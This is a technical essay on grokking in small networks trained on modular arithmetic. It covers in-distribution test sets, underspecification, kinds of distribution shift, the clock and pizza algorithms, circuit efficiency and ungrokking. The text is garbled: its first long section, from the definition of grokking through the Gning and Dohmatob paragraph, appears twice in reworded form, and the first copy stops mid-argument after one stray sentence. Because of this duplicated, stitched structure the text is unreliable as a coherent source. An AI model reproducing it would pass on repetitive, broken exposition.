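# Grokking and distribution shift: do rules learned on small algorithmic tasks hold outside the training data?

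## What grokking is and what its test set measures

Grokking is delayed generalisation. A neural network learns to answer every training example correctly but does no better than chance on other examples. Much later, after further training with no visible benefit, its accuracy on the other examples rises to nearly perfect. Researchers at OpenAI first described the effect in a 2021 workshop paper, *Grokking*, by Power, Burda and colleagues. The name comes from a verb that Robert Heinlein coined in the novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, where it roughly means to understand something thoroughly.

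The name "grokking" suggests that the network stops memorising and finds the rule. How far that is true depends on what the unseen examples can test. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a measure of error on a fixed collection of examples called the training set. The test set is a second collection that is not used to adjust the weights. Weight decay is a training penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. A common explanation of grokking is that a circuit that computes answers with smaller weights replaces one that stores them.

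### The original experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues published the full account, *Grokking*, in January 2022. They trained small networks to fill in the blanks of operation tables, which give one answer for every pair of entries, as a multiplication table does. Many of the tables used modular arithmetic. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p, the modulus. With p = 97, 50 + 60 gives 13. The other tables covered modular subtraction and division, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations of five objects.

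The network was a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, with two layers, a width of 128, four attention heads and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. It took each equation as a sequence of symbols and had to predict the last one, the answer. Every number had its own arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 13 follows 12 or that 50 has two digits. For each run, the researchers randomly chose a fraction of all the equations for training and tested on the rest.

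Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half of the table for training. Accuracy on the training cells came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 optimisation steps. The model showed very little sign of generalising to the held-out cells until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy on them approached perfection only near 1,000,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, defines the grokking delay as the ratio of the time to near-perfect held-out accuracy to the time to near-perfect training accuracy, which here is roughly a thousand. The researchers left out weight decay in this run to show how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other runs used strong weight decay and a budget of 100,000 steps.

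The length of the delay depends heavily on the fraction of the table in the training set. With about 25–30% of the permutation table in training, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With large fractions, training and test accuracy rise nearly together. That is why *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on only 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs for addition modulo 97. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the other adjustments that Power and colleagues tried. On one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y, the networks memorised the training data but never generalised within the budget, even with 95% of the table in training.

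During the plateau, the weights keep changing because the model can become more confident in answers it already gets right, which lowers the training loss. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, repeated the experiment on addition modulo 97, training on half the table. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 1,000 passes through the data, but training loss kept falling, from about 0.002 to about 0.0002 by the time held-out accuracy neared 99%.

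### Held-out cells come from the same table

The grokking test is in-distribution, meaning that its examples are unseen but drawn in the same way as the training examples. The held-out pairs are new, but they come from the same finite table, and every symbol in them also appears in the training set. In addition modulo 97, each number appears as an operand in 193 cells. Even if the training set is only one fifth of the table, the chance that it omits a given number is less than one in a billion billion.

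The table below shows addition modulo 5, with a possible set of held-out cells in bold. Its small size makes the limits of such a test easy to see.

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 1 | 2 | **3** | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | **2** | 3 | **4** | 0 |
| 2 | **2** | 3 | 4 | 0 | **1** |
| 3 | 3 | **4** | 0 | **1** | 2 |
| 4 | **4** | 0 | **1** | 2 | 3 |

A network that has only stored the plain cells has no basis for answering 2 + 4. The achievement in grokking is that the network fills in all the bold cells, which it could not do by storing the plain ones alone. But many functions fill in the bold cells correctly, including these three. The remainder rule adds the numbers and takes the remainder after division by 5. The subtract-once rule adds them and subtracts 5 if the sum is 5 or more. The complete list holds the 25 answers and returns 0 for anything else.

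| Input | Remainder rule | Subtract-once rule | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6, 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 7, 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 9, 8 | 2 | 12 | 0 |

All three give the same answers on all 25 cells, so no choice of held-out cells can distinguish them. Outside the table their answers differ for some inputs, but the subtract-once rule is still right for 6 + 2. That rule is a heuristic, a partial rule that gives the right answer only for some range or pattern of inputs. An experimenter cannot find out which function Power and colleagues' kind of network has learned just by entering 7, since a network trained modulo 5 would have no symbol for 7. The experimenter has to change the set-up first, for instance by writing numbers as digits.

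This problem, called underspecification, occurs throughout machine learning. Training can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents this in computer vision, medical imaging and language processing.

Random held-out examples can also be easier than they look, because the training set may contain every step needed to solve them. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) split the 10,000 possible sums of two two-digit numbers at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. A simple baseline collected the single-digit steps that occur in the training sums (two digits and an incoming carry give one digit and an outgoing carry) and combined them to answer the held-out sums. The training sums contained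 all 200 possible steps, so the baseline got every held-out sum right. On another split, which excluded sustained runs of carries from training, the same baseline got none right.

### What can change between training and test

Distribution shift is a difference between how training and test inputs are generated, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on test inputs generated differently from the training inputs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) states formally that minimising error on examples from one distribution, as training does, by definition leaves performance on any other distribution undetermined. High OOD accuracy must therefore come from something other than low training error, such as the architecture, the weight decay or a chance similarity between the two kinds of input.

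The word covers very different changes. These six matter most for the question of whether a learned rule holds:

- Moved position or new wording. The sum is an old one, but filler text pushes it to a later place in the input, as in *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026), or a different phrase introduces it.
- Longer inputs. A network trains on two-digit sums and faces three-digit ones; correct answers here are called length generalisation. In Shintani's experiments the trouble started before the numbers grew. A network that got 92% of two-digit sums exactly right got fewer than 0.1% right when the same sums had leading zeros, as in 049+007.
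- New combinations of known facts. A network knows who Anna's mother is and where that woman was born, and has to say where Anna's mother was born. This is two-hop composition, and the mother is the bridge entity, the item that links the two facts.
- New tasks. After training on tables for 2a + 3b and 4a + b modulo a prime, the network has to work out a table with other coefficients from a few examples.
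- Small perturbations. Someone changes the pixels of a handwritten digit slightly, in whatever way is most likely to upset the classifier.
- Altered problems. A school word problem gets new names and numbers, or an extra sentence that has no bearing on the answer.

In most of these cases, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to each input stays the same, which is usually called covariate shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language systems, treats generalisation to new combinations, to new tasks and to perturbed inputs as separate types. Success at one type isn't evidence of success at another until someone shows that the two are connected.

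### Whether the delay itself comes from a mismatch

The grokking test is called in-distribution because the experimenter picks its cells in the same way as the training cells. But in *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) argue that a small training set delays generalization because it differs statistically from the test set. If so, deliberately making the two sets differ should produce the delay even with plenty of training data.

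The researchers built two artificial datasets of points in a 117-dimensional space, which the network has to sort into four classes. Each class is made up of subclasses, which are bell-shaped clouds of points. To create a shift, the researchers shrink some subclasses in the training set to a fraction f of the size of the others, keeping the total number of training points fixed. At f = 1 all subclasses are the same size, and at f = 0 the chosen ones are removed. With 2,000 training points, eight subclasses and f = 0.2 for one subclass per class, the four reduced subclasses get 84 points each and the other four get 416 each.

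In the equidistant dataset, each class has two subclasses, and all eight clouds of points are equally far apart. When the researchers removed the chosen subclasses entirely, test accuracy stayed on a plateau. When they restored 20% of those subclasses' usual number of points, accuracy rose late, with the same number of training passes and the same total number of points. They report that 1% was enough, and that strong imbalances still produced the delay with 4,000 and 5,000 training points, where balanced sampling makes it weaker.

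The equivariant dataset has ten subclasses per class, and those of one class lie closer to each other than to those of other classes. Late generalisation appeared on this dataset even at f = 0, where the network classified clouds it had never seen. The researchers' explanation was that a missing cloud lies near the others in its class, so what the network learns about them also applies to it. In the equidistant dataset, nothing in the training set indicates which class a missing cloud belongs to.

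The comparison at a fixed number of points is a good one, and the results, averaged over ten runs, were much the same for a simple layered network and a two-layer transformer. Another experiment used images of handwritten digits. But every reported run started from weights multiplied by eight and used a small weight decay, and large initial weights are known to bring on grokking. The experiments therefore show that a shift can switch the delay on and off under those conditions, but not that a shift is enough without them. Extending the results from clouds of points to operation tables also relies on analogy.

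A cleaner argument for the role of sampling came two years earlier. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied a linear model that learns to copy another linear model. Training and test inputs come from the same bell-shaped distribution, so there is no shift in the sense defined above. A finite training sample is nevertheless lopsided: by chance its points vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Training corrects errors quickly in the first kind of direction and slowly in the second, and errors in the second kind barely register in the training loss while they count in full on the test set. Training accuracy therefore saturates first. With λ for the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples, and η for the learning rate, the delay is approximately

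Δt ≈ ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²).

The delay vanishes when training examples are plentiful and grows without limit as λ approaches 1. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.9 makes it about 1,400 times longer. Levi and colleagues add that nothing in this model resembles a shift from memorisation to understanding. Test loss falls smoothly, and accuracy jumps because it counts an answer as right only once its error drops below a threshold.

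Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, also draw training and test data from one distribution, but find another source of delay. Their inputs contain one faint feature that always reveals the label and many noise features unrelated to the label. In a small sample, the noise correlates with the labels by chance, so the model uses it to fit most training examples almost at once. The model learns the faint feature much more slowly, and the fainter the feature, the longer this takes. They prove that the delay can occur without weight decay. If they are right, Carvalho and colleagues have found only one way to produce grokking, and "distribution shift" is too strong a name for what is often just a small sample.

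I would keep the two ideas apart.

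## What grokking is and what its test set measures

In machine learning, grokking is delayed generalisation. A neural network learns to answer every example it trains on but does no better than chance on other examples. Much later in training, its accuracy on those other examples becomes nearly perfect. Power, Burda and colleagues (2021) first described the effect in *Grokking*, a workshop paper from OpenAI. The name comes from a verb that Robert Heinlein coined in the novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, meaning roughly to understand something thoroughly.

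The name "grokking" suggests that the network stops memorising and finds the rule, but how far this is true depends on what the unseen examples can test. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a measure of error on a fixed collection of examples called the training set. The test set is a second collection that is not used to change the weights. Weight decay is a training penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. A common explanation of grokking is that a circuit that stores answers is replaced by one that computes them with smaller weights.

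### The original experiment

In the full account, *Grokking* (January 2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks to fill in the blanks of operation tables, which give one answer for every pair of entries, as a multiplication table does. Many of the tables used modular arithmetic. Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus, so with p = 97, 50 + 60 gives 13. Other tables covered modular subtraction and division, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations of five objects.

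The network was a transformer, the architecture behind large language models. It had two layers, a width of 128, four attention heads and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. It read each equation as a row of separate symbols and had to predict the last one, the answer. Every number had its own arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 13 follows 12 or that 50 has two digits. For each run, the researchers trained the network on a random subset of all the equations and tested it on the rest.

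Their best-known run trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Accuracy on the training cells was close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 optimisation steps. The held-out cells showed very little sign of generalisation until about 100,000 steps, and accuracy on them approached perfection only near 1,000,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, defines the grokking delay as the ratio of the two times to near-perfect accuracy, here roughly a thousand. The researchers designed this run to show how late generalisation can begin, and used no weight decay. Most of their other runs used strong weight decay and a limit of 100,000 steps.

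The length of the delay depends heavily on the fraction of the table in the training set. For the permutation table, with about 25–30% of the cells in training, removing one more percentage point raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With large fractions, training and test accuracy rise nearly together, so *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on only 1,882 of the 9,409 pairs for addition modulo 97. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the other adjustments that Power and colleagues tried. For one polynomial, x³ + xy² + y, the networks memorised their examples but never generalised within the budget, even with 95% of the table in training.

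Accuracy doesn't capture all the changes during the plateau. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, repeated the experiment on addition modulo 97, with half the table as training data. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 1,000 passes through the data, but training loss kept falling, from about 0.002 to about 0.0002 by the time held-out accuracy neared 99%. The weights keep changing because the model can still become more confident in answers it already gets right.

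### Held-out cells come from the same table

The grokking test is in-distribution, meaning that its examples are unseen but drawn in the same way as the training examples. The held-out cells are new pairs from the same finite table, and every symbol in them also appears in the training data. For addition modulo 97, each number is an operand in 193 cells. Even if the training set is only a fifth of the table, the probability that a given number is missing from it is below one in a billion billion.

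The limits of such a test are easy to see in a smaller table. This one shows addition modulo 5, with a possible set of held-out cells in bold.

| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | 1 | 2 | **3** | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | **2** | 3 | **4** | 0 |
| 2 | **2** | 3 | 4 | 0 | **1** |
| 3 | 3 | **4** | 0 | **1** | 2 |
| 4 | **4** | 0 | **1** | 2 | 3 |

A network that has only stored the plain cells has no basis for answering 2 + 4. The achievement in grokking is that the network fills in all the bold cells correctly. But many functions give the correct answers for those cells. For example, the remainder rule adds the numbers and takes the remainder after division by 5. The subtract-once rule adds them and subtracts 5 if the sum is 5 or more. A complete list stores the 25 answers and returns 0 for anything else.

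| Input | Remainder rule | Subtract-once rule | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6, 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 7, 4 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 9, 8 | 2 | 12 | 0 |

All three agree on all 25 cells, so no choice of held-out cells can distinguish them. Outside the table they can give different answers, though the subtract-once rule is still right for some inputs, such as 6 + 2. That rule is a heuristic, meaning a rule that gives the right answer only for some range or pattern of inputs. A network like Power and colleagues' can't be tested on 7 directly to find out which function it has learned, because after training modulo 5 it would have no symbol for 7. An experimenter would first have to change the set-up, for instance by writing numbers as digits.

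This problem is general in machine learning and is called underspecification. The same training procedure can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents this in computer vision, medical imaging and language processing.

Random held-out examples can also be easier than they look. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) randomly split the 10,000 possible sums in ordinary two-digit addition, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. A simple baseline collected the single-digit steps in the training sums (two digits and an incoming carry give one digit and an outgoing carry) and combined them to answer the test sums. Only 200 such steps exist, and the training sums contained every one that the test sums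 needed, so the baseline got all of them right. On another split, which kept sustained runs of carrying out of the training set, it got none right.

### What can change between training and test

Under distribution shift, test inputs are generated differently from training inputs, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on those test inputs. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) states formally that training minimises error on examples from one distribution, which by definition leaves performance on any other distribution undetermined. A high OOD score must therefore come from something other than minimising training error, such as the architecture, weight decay or a chance resemblance between the two kinds of input.

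The term covers very different changes. Six of them matter for the question of whether a learned rule holds:

- Moved position or new wording. The sum is an old one, but filler text pushes it to a later place in the input, as in *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026), or a different phrase introduces it.
- Longer inputs. A network trains on two-digit sums and faces three-digit ones; correct answers here count as length generalisation. In Shintani's experiments the trouble started before the numbers grew. A network that got 92% of two-digit sums exactly right got fewer than 0.1% right when the same sums had leading zeros, as in 049+007.
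- New combinations of known facts. A network has learned who Anna's mother is and where that woman was born, and now has to give the birthplace of Anna's mother. This is two-hop composition, and the mother is the bridge entity, the item that links the two facts.
- New tasks. After training on tables for 2a + 3b and 4a + b modulo a prime, the network has to fill in a table with other coefficients.
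- Small perturbations. Someone changes the pixels of a handwritten digit slightly, in whatever way is most likely to upset the classifier.
- Altered problems. A school word problem gets new names and numbers, or an extra sentence that has no bearing on the answer.

In most of these cases, the mix of inputs changes but the correct answer to each input stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language systems, lists compositional, cross-task and robustness generalisation as separate types. Success at one type is not evidence of success at another unless someone has shown that the two are connected.

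### Whether the delay itself comes from a mismatch

The grokking test set counts as in-distribution because the experimenter picks its cells in the same way as the training cells. But Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Grokking Explained* that a small training set delays generalization because it differs statistically from the test set. If so, deliberately making the two sets differ should produce the delay even with plenty of data.

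The researchers built two artificial datasets to test this. The network has to sort points in a 117-dimensional space into four classes, each made up of subclasses that are bell-shaped clouds of points. To create a shift, the researchers give some subclasses only a fraction f as many training points as the others, while keeping the total number of training points fixed. Setting f = 1 leaves those subclasses unchanged, and f = 0 removes them. With 2,000 points, eight subclasses and f = 0.2 for one subclass per class, the four reduced subclasses get 84 points each and the other four get 416 each.

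In the equidistant dataset, each class has two subclasses, and all eight subclasses are equally far from one another. When the researchers removed all the points in the chosen subclasses, test accuracy stayed on a plateau. When they put back 20% of the usual number, with the same total number of points and passes through the data, accuracy rose late in training. They report that even 1% was enough, and that strong imbalances still delayed the rise with 4,000 and 5,000 training points, sizes at which balanced sampling weakens the delay.

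The equivariant dataset has ten subclasses per class, and subclasses of the same class lie closer to each other than to those of other classes. Late generalisation appeared here even at f = 0, when the network correctly classified subclasses it had never seen. The researchers' explanation was that a missing subclass lies near the others in its class, so what the network learns about them also applies to it. In the equidistant dataset, nothing in the training set indicates which class a missing subclass belongs to.

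The comparison at a fixed number of points is a good one, and the results, averaged over ten runs, looked much the same for a simple layered network and a two-layer transformer. Carvalho and colleagues also ran an experiment on images of handwritten digits. But the reported runs all started from weights eight times their normal size and used a small weight decay, and the paper notes that earlier work had already tied grokking to large initial weights. The experiments show that a shift can switch the delay on and off under those conditions, but not that a shift is enough without them. Extending the results from clouds of points to operation tables also relies on analogy.

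A cleaner argument for the role of sampling had come two years earlier. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, studied a linear model that learns to copy another linear model. Training and test inputs come from the same bell-shaped distribution, so there is no shift in the sense defined above. A finite training sample is nevertheless lopsided: by chance its points vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Training corrects errors quickly where the points vary a lot and slowly where they don't, and the slow errors barely register in the training loss while they count in full on the test set. Training accuracy therefore saturates first. With λ for the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples, and η for the learning rate, the delay is approximately

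Δt ≈ ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / (2η(1 − √λ)²).

The delay vanishes when examples are plentiful and grows without limit as λ approaches 1. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.9 makes it about 1,400 times longer. Levi and colleagues add that nothing in this model resembles a shift from memorisation to understanding. Test loss falls smoothly, and accuracy jumps because an answer is scored as correct only once its error drops below a threshold.

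Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, also draw training and test data from the same distribution, but they find another source of delay. Their inputs contain one faint feature that always predicts the label and many noise features unrelated to it. In a small sample, the noise happens to correlate with the labels, so the model can fit most training examples almost immediately by using the noise. It learns the faint feature far more slowly, and fainter features take longer. They prove that the delay can occur without weight decay. If they are right, Carvalho and colleagues have found only one way to produce grokking, and the term "distribution shift" overstates what is often just the effect of a small sample.

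So the usual claim holds in a weaker form. The test is in-distribution because the same procedure picks the training and test cells, but the training cells may still represent the table poorly. Adding more training cells fixes this sampling mismatch but does not help the network handle numbers outside the table.

Tian and colleagues show that the choice of training cells can strongly affect held-out accuracy in modular addition itself. Because a + b equals b + a, every cell off the diagonal has a mirror, and a random split often puts a held-out cell's mirror into the training set. In the small table above, 0 + 3 is a held-out cell while 3 + 0 is a training cell. Tian and colleagues kept each pair of mirror cells on the same side of the split and changed nothing else. With 4,705 cells on one side and 4,704 on the other, held-out accuracy stayed low in ten runs with different splits. The late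 rise returned when they loosened the constraint until only 60% of mirror pairs shared a side. They attribute grokking to poor overlap between the weights that suit the training cells and the weights that suit the held-out ones. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) give a similar explanation in *Omnigrok*, attributing grokking to a mismatch between the training and test losses.

Their runs had no weight decay, so the failure may not be permanent under other settings. In any case, mirrors are not essential. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) reports that held-out accuracy on addition modulo 61 rose both in runs where about a third of the held-out pairs (798 to 827 out of 2,494) had their mirror in the training set and on a split with no such mirrors, though that split used 55% of the table for training instead of 33%. In *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023), a network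 under standard training did not give matching answers to a + b and b + a until it grokked, even for pairs in its training set, so learning that order doesn't matter is part of the late change.

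## Modular addition: the rule the network learns and how far it reaches

Accuracy on held-out cells cannot show whether a network has learned the remainder rule or a complete list of the table's answers, but reading its weights can, if the network is small enough. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. The transformer had a single layer with four attention heads, which carry information between positions in the input, and 512 neurons, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. The researchers trained it with strong weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted them, and accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

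### Addition as rotation

The network adds numbers the way a clock face does. Nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock, because fourteen steps of 30 degrees go once round the dial and two steps further. For a modulus p, each number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind round the circle. The computation has four steps:

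1. Every number symbol has an embedding, a learned list of 128 values. The embedding of a encodes cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of the point at angle wa on a circle. The embedding of b does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two points into the point for the sum, using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
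3. For each candidate answer c, the final weights compute the score cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the remainder of a + b.
4. The network adds up the scores for several frequencies and answers with the candidate that has the highest total.

The fourth step is needed because a single circle separates the 113 candidates poorly. With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. Using several frequencies widens the gap, because candidates that are next to each other on one circle are usually far apart on another. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 away from it, scores only about 2.6.

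### Evidence from removing parts

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in the weights. They found that the weights that turn neuron outputs into answer scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55% of the weights' size. The cosine formula, with one fitted coefficient per frequency, explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores over all combinations of a, b and c.

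The stronger evidence comes from ablations, experiments that delete or replace part of a network to see what changes. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply. Deleting any other frequency did no harm, and deleting all the others at once lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten patterns from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing. Replacing 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of one frequency, raised the loss by 3% and did not change accuracy.

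Together, these results show that the five frequencies are necessary and very nearly sufficient for the network's answers. The 70% improvement is small in absolute terms, because the loss was already below one millionth. Every ablation used pairs from the same 113 × 113 table, so the ablations confirm only how the network fills in that table.

The researchers used the same tools to find when the network learned the rule. Throughout training, they measured the loss with only the five frequencies kept and the training loss with those five removed. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training examples without using these frequencies. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it came to rely on them even for the training examples, while held-out accuracy hardly changed. From then until about epoch 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers and the test loss dropped. *On the Mechanism and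 Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a similar three-stage account for two-layer networks, in which weight decay prunes the frequencies that are not part of the solution. The sudden jump in accuracy therefore came after the circuit had been growing for thousands of epochs.

### The pizza algorithm

A network can fill in the addition table without using the rotation algorithm, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One, a standard transformer, learned the clock. In the other, they fixed the attention so that every position had equal weight. That network could add the embeddings of a and b but could not easily multiply them together, which the clock requires.

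It averages them instead. The midpoint between the points for a and b is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

Its direction is half the angle of the sum, or exactly opposite to that, so all pairs with the same remainder have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. The region nearest to each line looks like two slices of a pizza that point in opposite directions. To find the slice, the neurons have to double the angle and treat both ends of the line alike. They can do both with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, never more than 0.17 away from it. Two neurons are enough to make one absolute value. The score for candidate c comes out as

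|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)),

which is the clock's score times a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are.

Zhong and colleagues used that factor, and the averaging, to tell the two algorithms apart:

- Gradient symmetry. The gradient measures how a score responds to a small change in an embedding. The pizza depends only on the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either has the same effect. The average similarity of the two gradients (1 means the same direction) was 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in the standard one.
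- Distance irrelevance. This is the typical spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread among all pairs. It is low if the difference between the inputs determines the score. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 without.
- Fit of the formulas. When the researchers reduced the embeddings to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's scores and the clock formula about 75%.

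They then varied the attention continuously between the two designs. Networks learned clocks when attention was strong and pizzas when it was weak, with a fairly sharp boundary that moved as they widened the network. Some networks probably mix the two. But these categories cover only networks whose embeddings form circles, which were 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the detailed analysis of those for later. Reviewing earlier work, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) adds that simple one-layer networks without attention use a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. So the rule a network learns for modular addition depends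 on its architecture.

### The same accuracy with different weak points

The difference is easiest to see with p = 7 and the single frequency k = 1, where the numbers 0 to 6 sit about 51.4 degrees apart on the circle. For 5 + 4, the clock adds 257.1 and 205.7 degrees, which goes past the full circle to 102.9 degrees, the angle of 2. The clock always gives the right answer a score of 1 and the nearest wrong answers a score of cos(2π/7), about 0.62. The pizza multiplies both scores by |cos(π(a−b)/7)|. The table gives the scores for four pairs whose sums all leave remainder 3 when divided by 7.

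| Pair | Distance between a and b | Clock, right answer | Clock, best wrong answer | Pizza, right answer | Pizza, best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 4, 6 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| 0, 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Both algorithms get all 49 pairs right, so their test accuracy is the same. The clock always scores the right answer 0.38 above the next highest answer. The pizza's margin is also 0.38 when the two numbers are equal, but only 0.08 when they lie nearly opposite each other on the circle. If an error lowered the right answer's score by 0.1, the clock would still get every pair right, but the pizza would get 14 of the 49 wrong.

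More circles help because they put different numbers opposite each other. With k = 2, pairs three apart get a factor of 0.90, and the weak pairs are those two apart. Zhong and colleagues saw the same pattern in their trained networks. When they kept only one circle in the pizza network, accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it was zero for certain values of a − b. With the three main circles it was 91.4%, and it reached 100% only with further circles in which nearly opposite numbers become neighbours. The clock network reached 100% with three circles. The researchers altered the embeddings, so these results don't measure how either network handles unusual inputs. But they show that two networks with perfect test scores can fail on different pairs when their embeddings are disturbed.

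### Why training keeps the rule, and when it loses it

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) propose a reason why a rule displaces memorised answers after training accuracy is perfect. Training rewards confident answers, which require larger scores and therefore larger weights, but weight decay penalises large weights. They call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. When two circuits both answer the training examples correctly, training can lower the total penalty by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. On this account, grokking happens when a generalising circuit is more efficient than a memorising one but takes longer to learn.

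They tested this explanation in a simulation with two fixed answer tables, one correct on all inputs and one correct only on the training examples. Training could adjust the strength of each table. Test loss fell late when the fully correct table needed smaller weights to produce the same output and was slower to learn. It never fell when that table needed larger weights, and it fell without delay when both tables were learned at the same speed.

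The size of the training set determines which circuit is more efficient, meaning which one produces equally large scores with smaller weights. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it needs larger weights as the set grows. A generalising circuit already gives the right answer to new examples, so its weights can stay the same. Memorising should be more efficient when there are very few examples, and the two circuits are equally efficient at some larger, critical data size. Varma and colleagues tested this by training one-layer transformers on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on so much of the addition table that the trigonometric algorithm produced nearly all of the scores. For equally large scores, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the data grew, and the generalising ones did not. Results varied widely between random starts, though, and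 a few memorising networks were more efficient than generalising ones.

The theory predicts that a network that has learned the rule can stop generalizing if training continues on too little data, an effect the researchers call ungrokking. They took networks that had learned the whole table modulo 113 and continued training them on a small part of it. The smaller set contained only cells the networks already answered correctly, so nothing in it contradicted the rule. When the set was small enough, accuracy on the other cells collapsed, in many runs nearly to zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The drop occurred over a narrow range of set sizes, and changing the strength of the weight decay hardly moved that range. This also fits the theory, because the penalty applies to both circuits alike. Similar drops occurred on many other operation tables.

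Semi-grokking, a late rise to only partial accuracy, should occur near the critical size if training keeps a mixture of both circuits. The evidence for it is weaker. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended that way, and one illustrative run finished at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully, and the researchers guess that some of the six would have done the same with longer training. The critical size also depends on the network's starting point. Networks trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with around 2,000 pairs, whereas networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept".

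The larger gap in the theory is that it relies on weight decay, which Power and colleagues' best-known run did not use. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting the weights, has a similar bias toward efficient circuits, but they did not test this. I find ungrokking the most informative result on distribution shift because the change in the data is so mild. A network that has learned the correct rule can lose it when training continues on fewer examples, even if all of them are correct.

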